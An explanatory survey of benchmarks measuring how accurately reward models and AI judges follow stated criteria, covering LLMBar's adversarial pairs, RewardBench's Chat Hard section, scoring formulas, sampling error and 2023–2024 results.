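# How well off-the-shelf reward models and AI judges follow stated criteria: benchmark results since 2023

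## Reward models, AI judges and how their accuracy is measured

Reward models and AI judges rate the responses that language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, write to prompts. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which developers use to rank responses or to train another model. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade responses, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. Both stand in for human raters, who are slower and cost more.

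Prompts often state a criterion the response must meet, such as covering a topic, keeping to a format or leaving out the letter u. A scorer that follows the criterion ranks a plain answer that meets it above a longer or more polished answer that does not. Since 2023, several benchmarks have measured how often scorers do this off the shelf, meaning as released, with no further training for the criterion. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reused those pairs in Chat Hard, a section of its benchmark RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF), which has 160 prompts with four responses each.

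### How a preference pair trains a reward model

Most reward models learn from human comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples, sample two responses from it for each prompt, and ask people which response is better. They fit a reward model to those choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned model it started as.

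The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. To turn such pairs into scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

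where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

For example, an annotator compares two responses to the prompt "Explain the tides in two sentences." Response A is dry but two sentences long, while response B is five lively paragraphs. The annotator chooses A, but the untrained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 2.0. The gap, A's score minus B's, is −0.8, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(−0.8) = 0.31, and the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. If training moves the scores to 1.8 for A and 1.3 for B, the gap becomes +0.5, the probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. The magnitude of the slope of the loss with respect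 to the gap also shrinks, from 0.69 to 0.38, so pairs in the wrong order change the model more than pairs it already ranks correctly.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions are equivalent whenever they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A single score therefore means little. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of −14.5, which a reader can interpret only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

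The label also doesn't record why the annotator preferred one answer. In the tides example, A may have won because it kept to two sentences or because the annotator liked its tone, and the training data would look the same either way. Most datasets leave out the rationale, so the model learns whatever features correlate with winning. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardAnything* that this is how reward models come to favour longer answers over accurate ones.

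### Four kinds of scorer

The reward model in the tides example was a classifier, the oldest of the four designs. It is also called a *scalar* or *discriminative* reward model. Developers replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the model with the loss above. The resulting model gives a score without an explanation.

A language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) is also a reward model, though nobody trained it to output a score. DPO skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues show that a policy π which solves the usual reinforcement-learning problem, starting from a reference model π_ref, satisfies

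r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its reference model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The comparison then depends on each response's log-ratio, which measures how much more probable the response became through training. Suppose the log-probability of response A rose from −45 to −42, and that of response B from −31 to −30. A gets the higher reward because it gained 3 and B gained 1, even though the trained model is still far more likely to write B.

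Scoring responses accurately with a DPO model requires its reference model. When Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models using only the policy's probabilities, without the reference model, average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18 points. With a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about chance. This is a practical problem because some developers release a DPO model without saying which reference model they used.

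A prompted AI judge needs no training. Its prompt contains the user's instruction and the responses, and it replies in text, either naming the better response or rating each one. Judges that compare responses are sensitive to the order in which they appear, so Zeng and colleagues show the judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. Judges that rate on a scale of 1 to 10 often give several responses the same number. When the correct response ties for the top rating, Malik and colleagues award half a point if it ties with one other response and a third of a point if it ties with two.

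The last group is judges trained for the task, often called generative reward models, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning and then a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a January 2026 paper, describes how the methods moved from better prompts alone to DPO and fine-tuning on example judgments, and more recently to reinforcement learning that rewards outputs a program can verify. Judges that reason at length before deciding, such as RM-R1 and JudgeLRM, belong to this group. *RightDiff* (2026) still sorts its competitors along these lines, into prompted judges, scalar models and generative reward models. The boundaries are not sharp. Lambert and colleagues would use "generative reward modeling" only when the verdicts feed into training, and call everything else LLM-as-a-judge.

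### Where the criterion sits

In the tides example, the criterion "in two sentences" is part of the user's instruction. The scorer has to find it in the prompt and weigh it heavily enough against everything else that makes a response attractive.

The alternative is to give the scorer a separate principle. Yu and colleagues write this as a function S(P, Q, X), where P is a principle in ordinary language, Q is the prompt and X is a response. The correct ranking of two responses can then reverse when the principle changes. For example, a customer-service chatbot may need short answers and a research assistant detailed ones, but the user's question doesn't indicate which is needed. Wang and colleagues narrow the task to a yes-or-no judgment of whether a response satisfies a principle. *SIGMA* (2026), a method that trains a model on its own judgments, narrows the task further by calling the judge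 separately for each item on a list of criteria. Each prompt includes only one criterion, with an instruction to ignore every other quality of the response. The reward is the average of the verdicts.

An ordinary classifier has no separate input for a principle. A developer can paste one into the prompt, but training on ordinary preference pairs does little to teach the model to use that text as a scoring rule. Some judges, such as RM-R1, write their own criteria before grading. Wang and colleagues point out that users cannot replace those criteria with their own, so this differs from following a principle supplied from outside.

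LLMBar, Chat Hard and Precise IF all put the criterion inside the user's instruction. In LLMBar, the criterion is the whole instruction, which one response follows and the other departs from. In Precise IF, it is a constraint, such as a ban on the letter u, that the builders appended to a real user's question. Some of the judge prompts that Zeng and colleagues tried add general rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, but those rules never restate what the particular instruction requires.

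This limits what the scores can show, because a judge that misses a constraint buried in a request might well catch it when asked to check only that constraint. Other benchmarks, including RABench from Yu and colleagues and PrincipleBench from Wang and colleagues, supply principles separately from the request.

### Accuracy and chance level

Accuracy is the share of items on which the scorer ranks the correct response first. For a pair, Lambert and colleagues count a win whenever the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, whether the gap is 0.01 or 10.

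The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two responses and 25% with four. A score of 40% is therefore worse than guessing on LLMBar, which uses two responses, but clearly better than guessing on Precise IF, which uses four. Scores also depend on how correct picks are counted. On PrincipleBench, a judge that compares two responses gets credit only if it picks the correct one in both orders. A judge that guesses independently each time would succeed 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first response would score zero. LLMBar averages accuracy over the two orders, so both judges would score 50% under its rule.

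A scorer that could not tell the responses apart would get about 50% of pairs right, so a score well below that suggests it is detecting some difference between them. One reward model that Zeng and colleagues tested got only 24 of 134 pairs right, or 18%, on a subset where the wrong response tends to look better. Reversing all its verdicts would give 82% accuracy. The model evidently detects a difference quite reliably but ranks by it in the wrong direction. Accuracy alone does not show which feature the model relies on, which might be length, tone, formatting or some mixture.

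Such pairs are adversarial, meaning that their builders deliberately made the wrong response look better. For LLMBar, they also discarded most candidates that ChatGPT-based judges got right, so a low score for ChatGPT on the remaining pairs partly reflects that filter. The reward model was not used in the filtering, so its 18% is stronger evidence of a real bias, although it may share some of ChatGPT's biases. Neither score estimates how often the scorer errs on everyday prompts.

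### Sampling error

Several of the subsets are small, and luck moves their scores by a good deal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a scorer gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

and the 95% confidence interval runs from p − 1.96 SE to p + 1.96 SE. For 46 pairs at 50% accuracy, SE is √(0.25/46) = 0.074, a margin of about 14 points either way. The table applies the formula to scorers that merely guess.

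| Items | Chance level | 95% margin | Scores that guessing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 pairs (LLMBar's smallest subset) | 50% | ±14 points | 36–64% |
| 134 pairs (its largest adversarial subset) | 50% | ±8 points | 42–58% |
| 456 pairs (all of Chat Hard) | 50% | ±5 points | 45–55% |
| 160 items with four responses (Precise IF) | 25% | ±7 points | 18–32% |

On Precise IF, a score under roughly 32% is indistinguishable from guessing. Two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained scored right at that border, with 51 of 160 items correct (31.9%). Chance matters much less on larger benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which has around 1,000 pairs in each domain, reports margins of error of about 3 points. If all 80 models on a leaderboard were guessing, about four would still fall outside the band expected from guessing.

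For small sets, the formula gives margins that are slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew, and found that with 100 items the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when measured accuracy is 0% or 100%. A scorer that gets all 46 pairs right, for example, receives a margin of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better at these extremes and gives a range of 92% to 100% in this example. When accuracy is near 50%, the two formulas give nearly the same interval. They also advise treating each subset separately, since items from different subsets are not draws from one pool, so the margin for Chat Hard as a whole is less reliable than it looks.

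Small test sets can still show large effects. A reward model that gets 12 of 46 pairs right has a Wilson interval of 16% to 40%, entirely below the 50% expected by chance. Asking a judge about each pair in both orders does not double the sample size, because the two verdicts on a pair are not independent.

The difference between two models' scores has its own margin of error. Suppose two models score 40% and 46% on Precise IF. If each had answered a different set of 160 items, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 11 points. But both answered the same items, and in such cases Miller recommends taking the difference item by item. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this method removes that shared variation. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the margin falls to about 8 points, which is still larger than the 6-point gap between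 the models.

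## 2023: judges and reward models fall for polished wrong answers

By mid-2023 many researchers were using AI judges to compare chatbots, and early results were encouraging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared judges' verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbots. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time, and GPT-3.5, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT, agreed 83% of the time. The gap between the two models was far wider on the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, which Zeng and colleagues published in October 2023. GPT-4 picked the correct response 73% of the time and ChatGPT 32%, well below chance.

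### Why earlier test sets were not enough

Zeng and colleagues argued that the earlier sets mixed correctness with taste. In one pair they discarded from AlpacaFarm, a collection of preference data, the instruction asks for a question that needs a yes-or-no answer. One response asks about lunch and the other about a meeting, and the lunch question is labeled as better. A judge that picks the meeting question is marked wrong, even though both responses follow the instruction. They also cited low agreement between human annotators, 66% on AlpacaFarm and 63% on MT-Bench, compared with 50% for random choice.

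Those two percentages make the earlier sets look worse than they are. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues counted a tie as a third possible verdict, so random agreement was 33%. Without ties, human agreement was 81%. For its figure, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared one crowdworker's choice with the majority of three others. The complaint about noisy labels therefore fits AlpacaFarm better than MT-Bench. But Zeng and colleagues also ran the same judges on three earlier sets, including MT-Bench, and found that weak and strong models scored about the same, which makes those sets little help in choosing a judge.

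LLMBar's builders sampled its 100 natural pairs from existing preference data and kept a pair only if one response was objectively better, often after editing it. One instruction said to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow," which could mean negating it or changing its word order. The builders rewrote the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and supplied a correct response, "Covered with snow were the trees."

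To check the labels, two of the paper's authors who had not curated the data judged a sample of 80 pairs. They agreed on 75 of them (94%), including 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs (95%, Wilson interval 86% to 98%). Both were experts who knew what the benchmark measured, so the 95% reflects careful reading by experts. Ordinary users might do worse, and Zeng and colleagues note that people, too, are often drawn to the more engaging response.

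### Four ways to make a wrong answer attractive

The instructions for the 319 adversarial pairs come from three public collections, Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT. The builders produced the wrong responses in four ways and named each subset after the method used.

**Neighbor** has 134 pairs. For each one, the builders took an instruction and searched the same collection for the most similar instruction that still asked for something different. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings, and capped it to exclude near-duplicates. The correct response was a weak model's answer to the original instruction, from a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The wrong response was the collection's answer to the neighbouring instruction, written by a stronger model or a person.

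For example, one instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The neighbouring instruction is to explain how to calculate the surface area of any cube. The correct response to the first instruction is just "96". The wrong response is a two-sentence explanation that ends with the formula 6s² and never gives the number.

For the 92 pairs in **GPTInst**, GPT-4 was prompted to write a neighbouring instruction, one whose correct answer would resemble a correct answer to the original without being one. ChatGPT then answered the new instruction, and its answer served as the wrong response to the original. In one pair, the original instruction asks about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", and the wrong response fluently explains the familiar idiom "bigger fish to fry". ChatGPT almost always failed when asked to write such instructions itself.

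**GPTOut** has 47 pairs. Its wrong answers come from GPT-4, which was prompted to answer the original instruction in a way that sounded correct but was unhelpful. Most attempts failed because the response was either right or obviously wrong. Some labels in the remaining pairs are debatable. In one pair, the user asks for a made-up nickname. The response labelled correct first asks for an interesting fact about the user, and the one labelled wrong offers "Nickname", which is useless but is still a nickname.

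The builders wrote the 46 **Manual** pairs themselves. One instruction is a question about what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct response is that Catalonia held an independence referendum. The wrong one is a long paragraph about Catalonia's location, culture and politics that never mentions the vote.

The builders then filtered the candidate pairs using four judge prompts from AlpacaFarm, run on ChatGPT. They showed each judge every pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair, and discarded the pair if five or more were correct. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand and repaired or removed faulty ones. In the cube example, LLaMA's original answer was 144, which is wrong, and the builders corrected it to 96 only after the pair had passed the filter. The ChatGPT judges had therefore compared the formula with a wrong number, so preferring the formula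 was reasonable.

### Scores on the adversarial pairs

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Plain" means the model was asked only which response was better. "Best" is the prompt with the highest adversarial average for that model. The adversarial average gives the four subsets equal weight, although Neighbor is almost three times the size of Manual.

| Scorer | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
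|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4, best | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2, plain | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Falcon-180B, plain | 76.0 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, plain | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, best | 76.0 | 35.8 | 34.8 | 59.6 | 43.5 | 43.4 |
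| ChatGPT, plain | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| ChatGPT, best | 82.5 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 38.3 | 43.5 | 38.9 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, simulated labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |
| SteamSHP | 63.5 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 31.1 |

Even GPT-4's best score was 12 points below expert agreement. Newer models have since scored far higher on the same pairs in *RewardBench*.

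Zeng and colleagues describe ChatGPT, LLaMA-2 and Falcon as worse than chance in one place and barely above it in another. In their detailed results, ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 averaged below 50% with every prompt. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT ranged from 30.6% to 38.9%, an older version reached at most 44.1%, and LLaMA-2 ranged from 32.6% to 43.4%. Falcon stayed between 47.6% and 51.4%, but mostly because it chose responses by their position, which gives about 50% under LLMBar's rule. With the plain prompt, it picked the same response in both orders on only 40% of the adversarial pairs.

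Adding general rules about following instructions to the prompt raised GPT-4's adversarial average from 73.1% to 80.8%. The best prompt kept these rules and had GPT-4 first write up to three questions specific to the instruction, such as whether a response gives exactly three tips, and then its own answer for comparison. That brought the average to 82.8%, and most of the total gain came from Neighbor. ChatGPT gained nothing from the rules alone and was still below 39% with all the additions.

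The reward models also did badly. Dubois and colleagues trained both AlpacaFarm models on comparisons between LLaMA-7B's responses. Crowdworkers labeled the comparisons for one model, and language models prompted to act as annotators labeled them for the other. Both did moderately well on the natural pairs, at 70% and 68%, so they did not generally prefer the worse response. On the adversarial pairs, they fell to 38.0% and 31.1%.

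SteamSHP, the third model, compares two responses directly. Its developers trained it on preferences from 18 Reddit communities and on Anthropic's helpfulness data, according to ATYUN's *SteamSHP-XL*. Hugging Face's *SteamSHP-Large*, which documents a smaller version, reports 72% accuracy at predicting which response people find more helpful. The larger model that Zeng and colleagues tested is slightly more accurate at this, but it scored 31.1% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

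The GPTOut subset is the exception to the pattern. The two AlpacaFarm models and LLaMA-2 scored between 51% and 60% on it, within the range expected from guessing on 47 pairs. The wrong response in each pair answers the same instruction as the correct one, and it isn't always longer or more detailed. In the nickname pair, for instance, it is much shorter.

### How much the filter explains

Apart from later repairs, the eight-verdict rule prevented the ChatGPT judges used in the filter from averaging above 50% on the pairs it let through. The final test gave ChatGPT different prompts. If its earlier verdicts had been random guesses, its score would have returned to about 50%. It stayed near 32%, which means that its errors were stable from one prompt to another. However, a filter that collects a model's stable errors will produce a low score for that model whatever their cause.

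The filtering did not use the reward models, but one of them was not fully independent of it. Dubois and colleagues drew their simulated labels from a pool of 13 annotators, four of which ran on ChatGPT and were apparently the same four that LLMBar used as a filter. The reward model trained on those labels may have learned some of ChatGPT's errors, so its 18% score on Neighbor is weaker as separate evidence.

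The other two models are a better test because their training labels came from people. Counting every pair equally, the AlpacaFarm model with human labels got about 118 of 319 adversarial pairs right (37%), and SteamSHP got about 90 (28%). Guessing would produce 45% to 55%. So two models with no known link to ChatGPT tended to prefer the same wrong responses as ChatGPT.

The filter may still have exaggerated the effect, since it selects against any scorer whose errors resemble ChatGPT's. Suppose the builders start with 1,000 candidate pairs and discard the 700 that ChatGPT judges correctly. A reward model ranks 600 of the 1,000 correctly. If its errors were unrelated to ChatGPT's, it would be right on about 180 of the remaining 300, which is still 60%. But if the errors overlap, and the model is right on 500 of the discarded pairs and 100 of the remaining ones, it scores 33% on the finished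 benchmark even though it beat chance on the original candidates.

A score below 50% after filtering therefore shows that the reward model makes some of the same errors as ChatGPT, but not how often it would prefer an attractive wrong answer in unfiltered pairs. PaLM 2, which also took no part in the filtering, scored 61%, so scorers shared those errors to different degrees.

### Evidence from pairs without the filter

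Zeng and colleagues also built an extra set of 89 pairs that avoids this problem. They started with a weak model's response and a better-written one to the same instruction. Then they searched for a constraint that only the weak response happened to meet, such as containing exactly 23 words or leaving out the letter f. They added this constraint to the instruction and stated that it took priority over quality. They selected the pairs by hand, without the ChatGPT filter.

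With the general rules in the prompt, PaLM 2 scored 19% on these pairs, LLaMA-2 21% and ChatGPT 28%. GPT-4 scored 47%, and 56% with its best prompt. Scores between 40% and 60% are consistent with guessing. PaLM 2's low score is the most informative, because it had scored above chance on the main adversarial set. Language models are poor at counting words and letters, so the judges may not have known which response met the constraint. But a judge that failed to check the constraint and had no other basis for choosing would score around 50%. PaLM 2, LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT scored well below that, so they evidently chose the response that was better written.

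Another extra set keeps the responses but reverses the instruction. Each pair contains a helpful response and an unhelpful one. When the instruction was an ordinary request, LLaMA-2 chose the helpful response 99% of the time. When a prefix was added to request an unhelpful response, the unhelpful one became correct, but LLaMA-2 chose it only 6% of the time. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the reversed version. The builders filtered this set with ChatGPT, which makes LLaMA-2's score somewhat less clear-cut. The result also suggests that "surface appeal" is too narrow a name for the bias, because LLaMA-2 preferred the response that better answered an ordinary request.

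Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, tested reward models on pairs similar to those in Neighbor, but without deliberately polishing the wrong answers or filtering the pairs adversarially. They matched instructions that looked alike but needed different answers, such as one asking for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models and one asking for those in additive models. Each reward model had to rank the answer to the given instruction above the answer to the other instruction. Models based on LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6% accuracy over four tasks, compared with an estimated 82.8% for people. On translation, where the rejected response translates a different sentence, the reward model's accuracy was only 56%.

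That result fits the low scores on Neighbor. A scorer that ignored the instruction and always preferred the better-written response would get about 50% on Shen and colleagues' pairs, where either response is equally likely to be the better-written one. It would score far below 50% on Neighbor, where the builders tried to put the better writing on the wrong side. The comparison is only approximate, because the reward models came from different groups and the tasks differ. Still, it suggests two separate weaknesses: the scorers make little use of the instruction, and something else about the response then decides the ranking.

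Length probably accounts for part of this in the AlpacaFarm models. Dubois and colleagues found that their human annotators chose the longer response 62% of the time and the response containing a list 69% of the time. The reward model trained on human labels appears to have picked up the preference for length. The responses it selected averaged 479 characters when it chose from 4 samples, 565 when it chose from 16, and 680 when it chose from 128. Some longer answers are better, so this trend alone does not prove an error.

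Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds no information. They took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding anything new, and inserted the rephrased list above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. The answers were not selected for difficulty, so this is good evidence that length alone misled the weaker judges of 2023.

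Length seems to mislead judges less consistently today. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, though with only one grading prompt. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the direction of the bias depended on the model. When one response had extra length, Llama and two other judges preferred it, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. All of them usually chose the longer response when the short one was incomplete. Neither result covers other kinds of appeal, such as a confident tone or an answer to a more familiar question.

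### Written reasoning did not help

Chain-of-thought prompting, a common way to improve a language model's answers by having it write out its reasoning first, made GPT-4 slightly worse on LLMBar. With the general rules in both prompts, its adversarial average fell from 80.8% to 76.6% when it had to explain its evaluation before naming a winner. Zeng and colleagues read the explanations and concluded that they were often more biased towards superficial quality than the direct verdicts.

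The fall of about 4 points is close to the margin of error for 319 pairs, even after accounting for the use of the same pairs with both prompts, but accuracy dropped on all four subsets. PaLM 2's accuracy fell much further, from 65.2% to 55.1%, while ChatGPT's rose from 30.6% to 33.2% and LLaMA-2's from 37.1% to 39.0%.

Changes in position bias explain much of this. A judge sees each pair in both orders and can be right twice, wrong twice, or right once, which counts as half. LLMBar's accuracy and consistency figures imply the following percentages of adversarial pairs for each outcome, first without written reasoning and then with it.

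| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76 → 70 | 15 → 17 | 9 → 12 |
| PaLM 2 | 51 → 25 | 21 → 15 | 28 → 60 |
| ChatGPT | 11 → 10 | 50 → 43 | 39 → 47 |
| LLaMA-2 | 23 → 14 | 49 → 36 | 28 → 49 |

Split verdicts, where a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, became more common for every judge in the table, which pulls accuracy towards 50% from either side. This is how ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 gained accuracy without getting more pairs right in both orders. PaLM 2 was wrong in both orders less often than before, so a stronger attraction to polished answers cannot explain its drop. Zeng and colleagues' explanation fits GPT-4 better, since about 2.5 points of its loss came from being wrong in both orders more often and the remaining 1.7 from extra splits.

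What the judge writes seems to affect how well it grades. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials with an ordinary prompt. When it had to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6 trials. When it solved the problem in a separate step, without seeing the responses, and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3. LLMBar's reasoning prompt instead asked for a brief explanation of the evaluation, written with both responses in view.

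LLMBar's extra pairs on addition in base 9, a number system without the digit 9, show the same contrast. One response adds in base 9 as instructed, and the other claims to but uses ordinary base 10. Zeng and colleagues picked sums that GPT-4 had got wrong when given few or no worked examples, which partly explains its low starting score of 21%. GPT-4 scored 22% when it explained its evaluation before giving a verdict, and 93.5% when it first wrote its own answer and questions about the instruction. Developers later began training judges to reason at length, which a later section covers.

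## 2024: RewardBench's Chat Hard section and what its average hides

RewardBench, launched in March 2024, was the first public benchmark for reward models. Its Chat Hard section includes all 419 LLMBar pairs, so every model on the leaderboard gets a score on them. That score averages easy and adversarial pairs, and in 2024 it overstated how well several leading models followed instructions.

### One average from six subsets

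Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models on four sections, called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, and added some older preference data at half weight. The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, which runs the leaderboard, kept 2,985 prompts out of 5,123 candidates. Chat Hard has 456 of them:

- 37 pairs from MT-Bench, in which one response had a rating of 7 or 8 out of 10 and the other a 5 or 6
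- LLMBar's 100 natural pairs
- LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs

Every pair in the section counts equally, so the adversarial pairs make up 70% of the score. Neighbor alone makes up 29% of the score. The 137 non-adversarial pairs, called ordinary pairs below, make up the other 30%.

The Chat section is far easier. Many of its 358 pairs compare a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, or a response rated 10 with one rated 1. Of the 20 best open models, 12 scored above 95% on Chat, but 11 of those scored between 51% and 66% on Chat Hard. The exception was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the overall leader in mid-2024, which scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard.

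The table gives accuracy in percent for five models. The last column comes from converting the subset scores back into numbers of pairs.

| Scorer | MT-Bench | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Chat Hard | Adversarial pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 86.5 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 67.6 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
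| UltraRM-13b | 86.5 | 85.0 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 53.2 | 43.5 | 58.6 | 47.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 91.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 | 57.2 | 42.6 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 78.4 | 80.0 | 31.3 | 23.9 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 45.8 | 31.3 |

### How an above-chance average hides a below-chance result

Starling-RM-34B was first overall in the launch post for *RewardBench*. Its 57.2% on Chat Hard looks like a modest success. In pairs, it is 261 right out of 456. The model got 91 of the 100 natural pairs and 34 of the 37 MT-Bench pairs, which makes 125 of 137, or 91.2%. That leaves 136 of the 319 adversarial pairs, or 42.6%. The weighted sum is

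0.30 × 91.2 + 0.70 × 42.6 = 57.2.

Starling-RM-34B, the leader at launch, scored 42.6% on the pairs that make the section hard, just below the range expected from guessing. The GPTOut subset, where both responses answer the same instruction, raised that score, with 36 of 47 pairs right. On the other three adversarial subsets, the model got 100 of 272 right, or 37%.

ArmoRM got 93 natural and 32 MT-Bench pairs right, also 125 of 137 in total. The whole 20-point gap between the two models on Chat Hard therefore comes from the adversarial pairs, where ArmoRM got 225 right (70.5%). That is well above chance and close to GPT-4's 2023 score on the same pairs with the plain prompt, which was about 71% when every pair counts equally.

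A model that got 125 ordinary pairs right and guessed on the adversarial ones would score about 62% on Chat Hard. It would need only 103 of the 319 adversarial pairs, or 32%, to reach 50%. Comparing this average with the usual chance level of 50% is therefore misleading. Only a score above 65% rules out a below-chance result on the adversarial pairs, because the ordinary pairs can contribute up to 30 points and chance performance on the adversarial ones adds about 35.

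Models with nearly the same Chat Hard average can also differ considerably on its adversarial pairs. UltraRM-13b scored 58.6% on Chat Hard and 47.0% on the adversarial pairs alone, Tulu-2-DPO-13B scored 58.3% and 51.7%, and Starling-RM-34B scored 57.2% and 42.6%. Tulu-2-DPO-13B's scores also varied between adversarial subsets, with 72% on Neighbor and 25% on GPTInst.

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat nearly matches ArmoRM on the adversarial pairs, with 224 correct against 225, but it's doubtful that it uses the instructions as well. It scored only 57.3% on the easy Chat section, where the correct response usually comes from a much better model, but 83.6% on Neighbor, where the wrong response usually comes from the better writer. A model that somewhat favored plainer answers would show that pattern whether or not it understood the request. Its 71% on the natural pairs suggests that it did use the instruction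 to some extent. Lambert and colleagues note that several models trained with DPO, as this one was, did well on Chat Hard and poorly overall.

A bias against polished responses can therefore inflate a model's score on adversarial pairs. High accuracy on both easy and adversarial pairs is better evidence that a model follows criteria than high accuracy on either alone. In mid-2024, ArmoRM was the only open model near the top of the leaderboard that clearly had both.

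### From 57% to 91% in six months

Leading models' Chat Hard scores rose quickly during 2024. The table's average weights the four main sections equally, as later publications do, and leaves out the older preference data.

| Date | Model | Chat Hard | Four-section average |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Starling-RM-34B | 57.2 | 82.7 |
| June 2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.8 | 90.8 |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 87.1 | 92.2 |
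| September 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 92.5 |
| September 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.4 | 93.8 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | at least 85 | 96.4 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | at least 91 | 97.8 |

The table has no separate Chat Hard scores for the 2025 models, but their averages imply a minimum. To average 97.8%, the 40M model must have scored at least about 91% on Chat Hard, even if it was perfect on the other three sections.

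An average this high leaves little room for a low score on the adversarial pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B got 417 of 456 pairs right. Even if all 39 errors fell on adversarial pairs, it would still have got 280 of 319 right, or 88%. GPT-4 with its best prompt in 2023 got about 84% by the same count. A reward model that prefers the polished wrong answer on most LLMBar pairs could no longer rank near the top.

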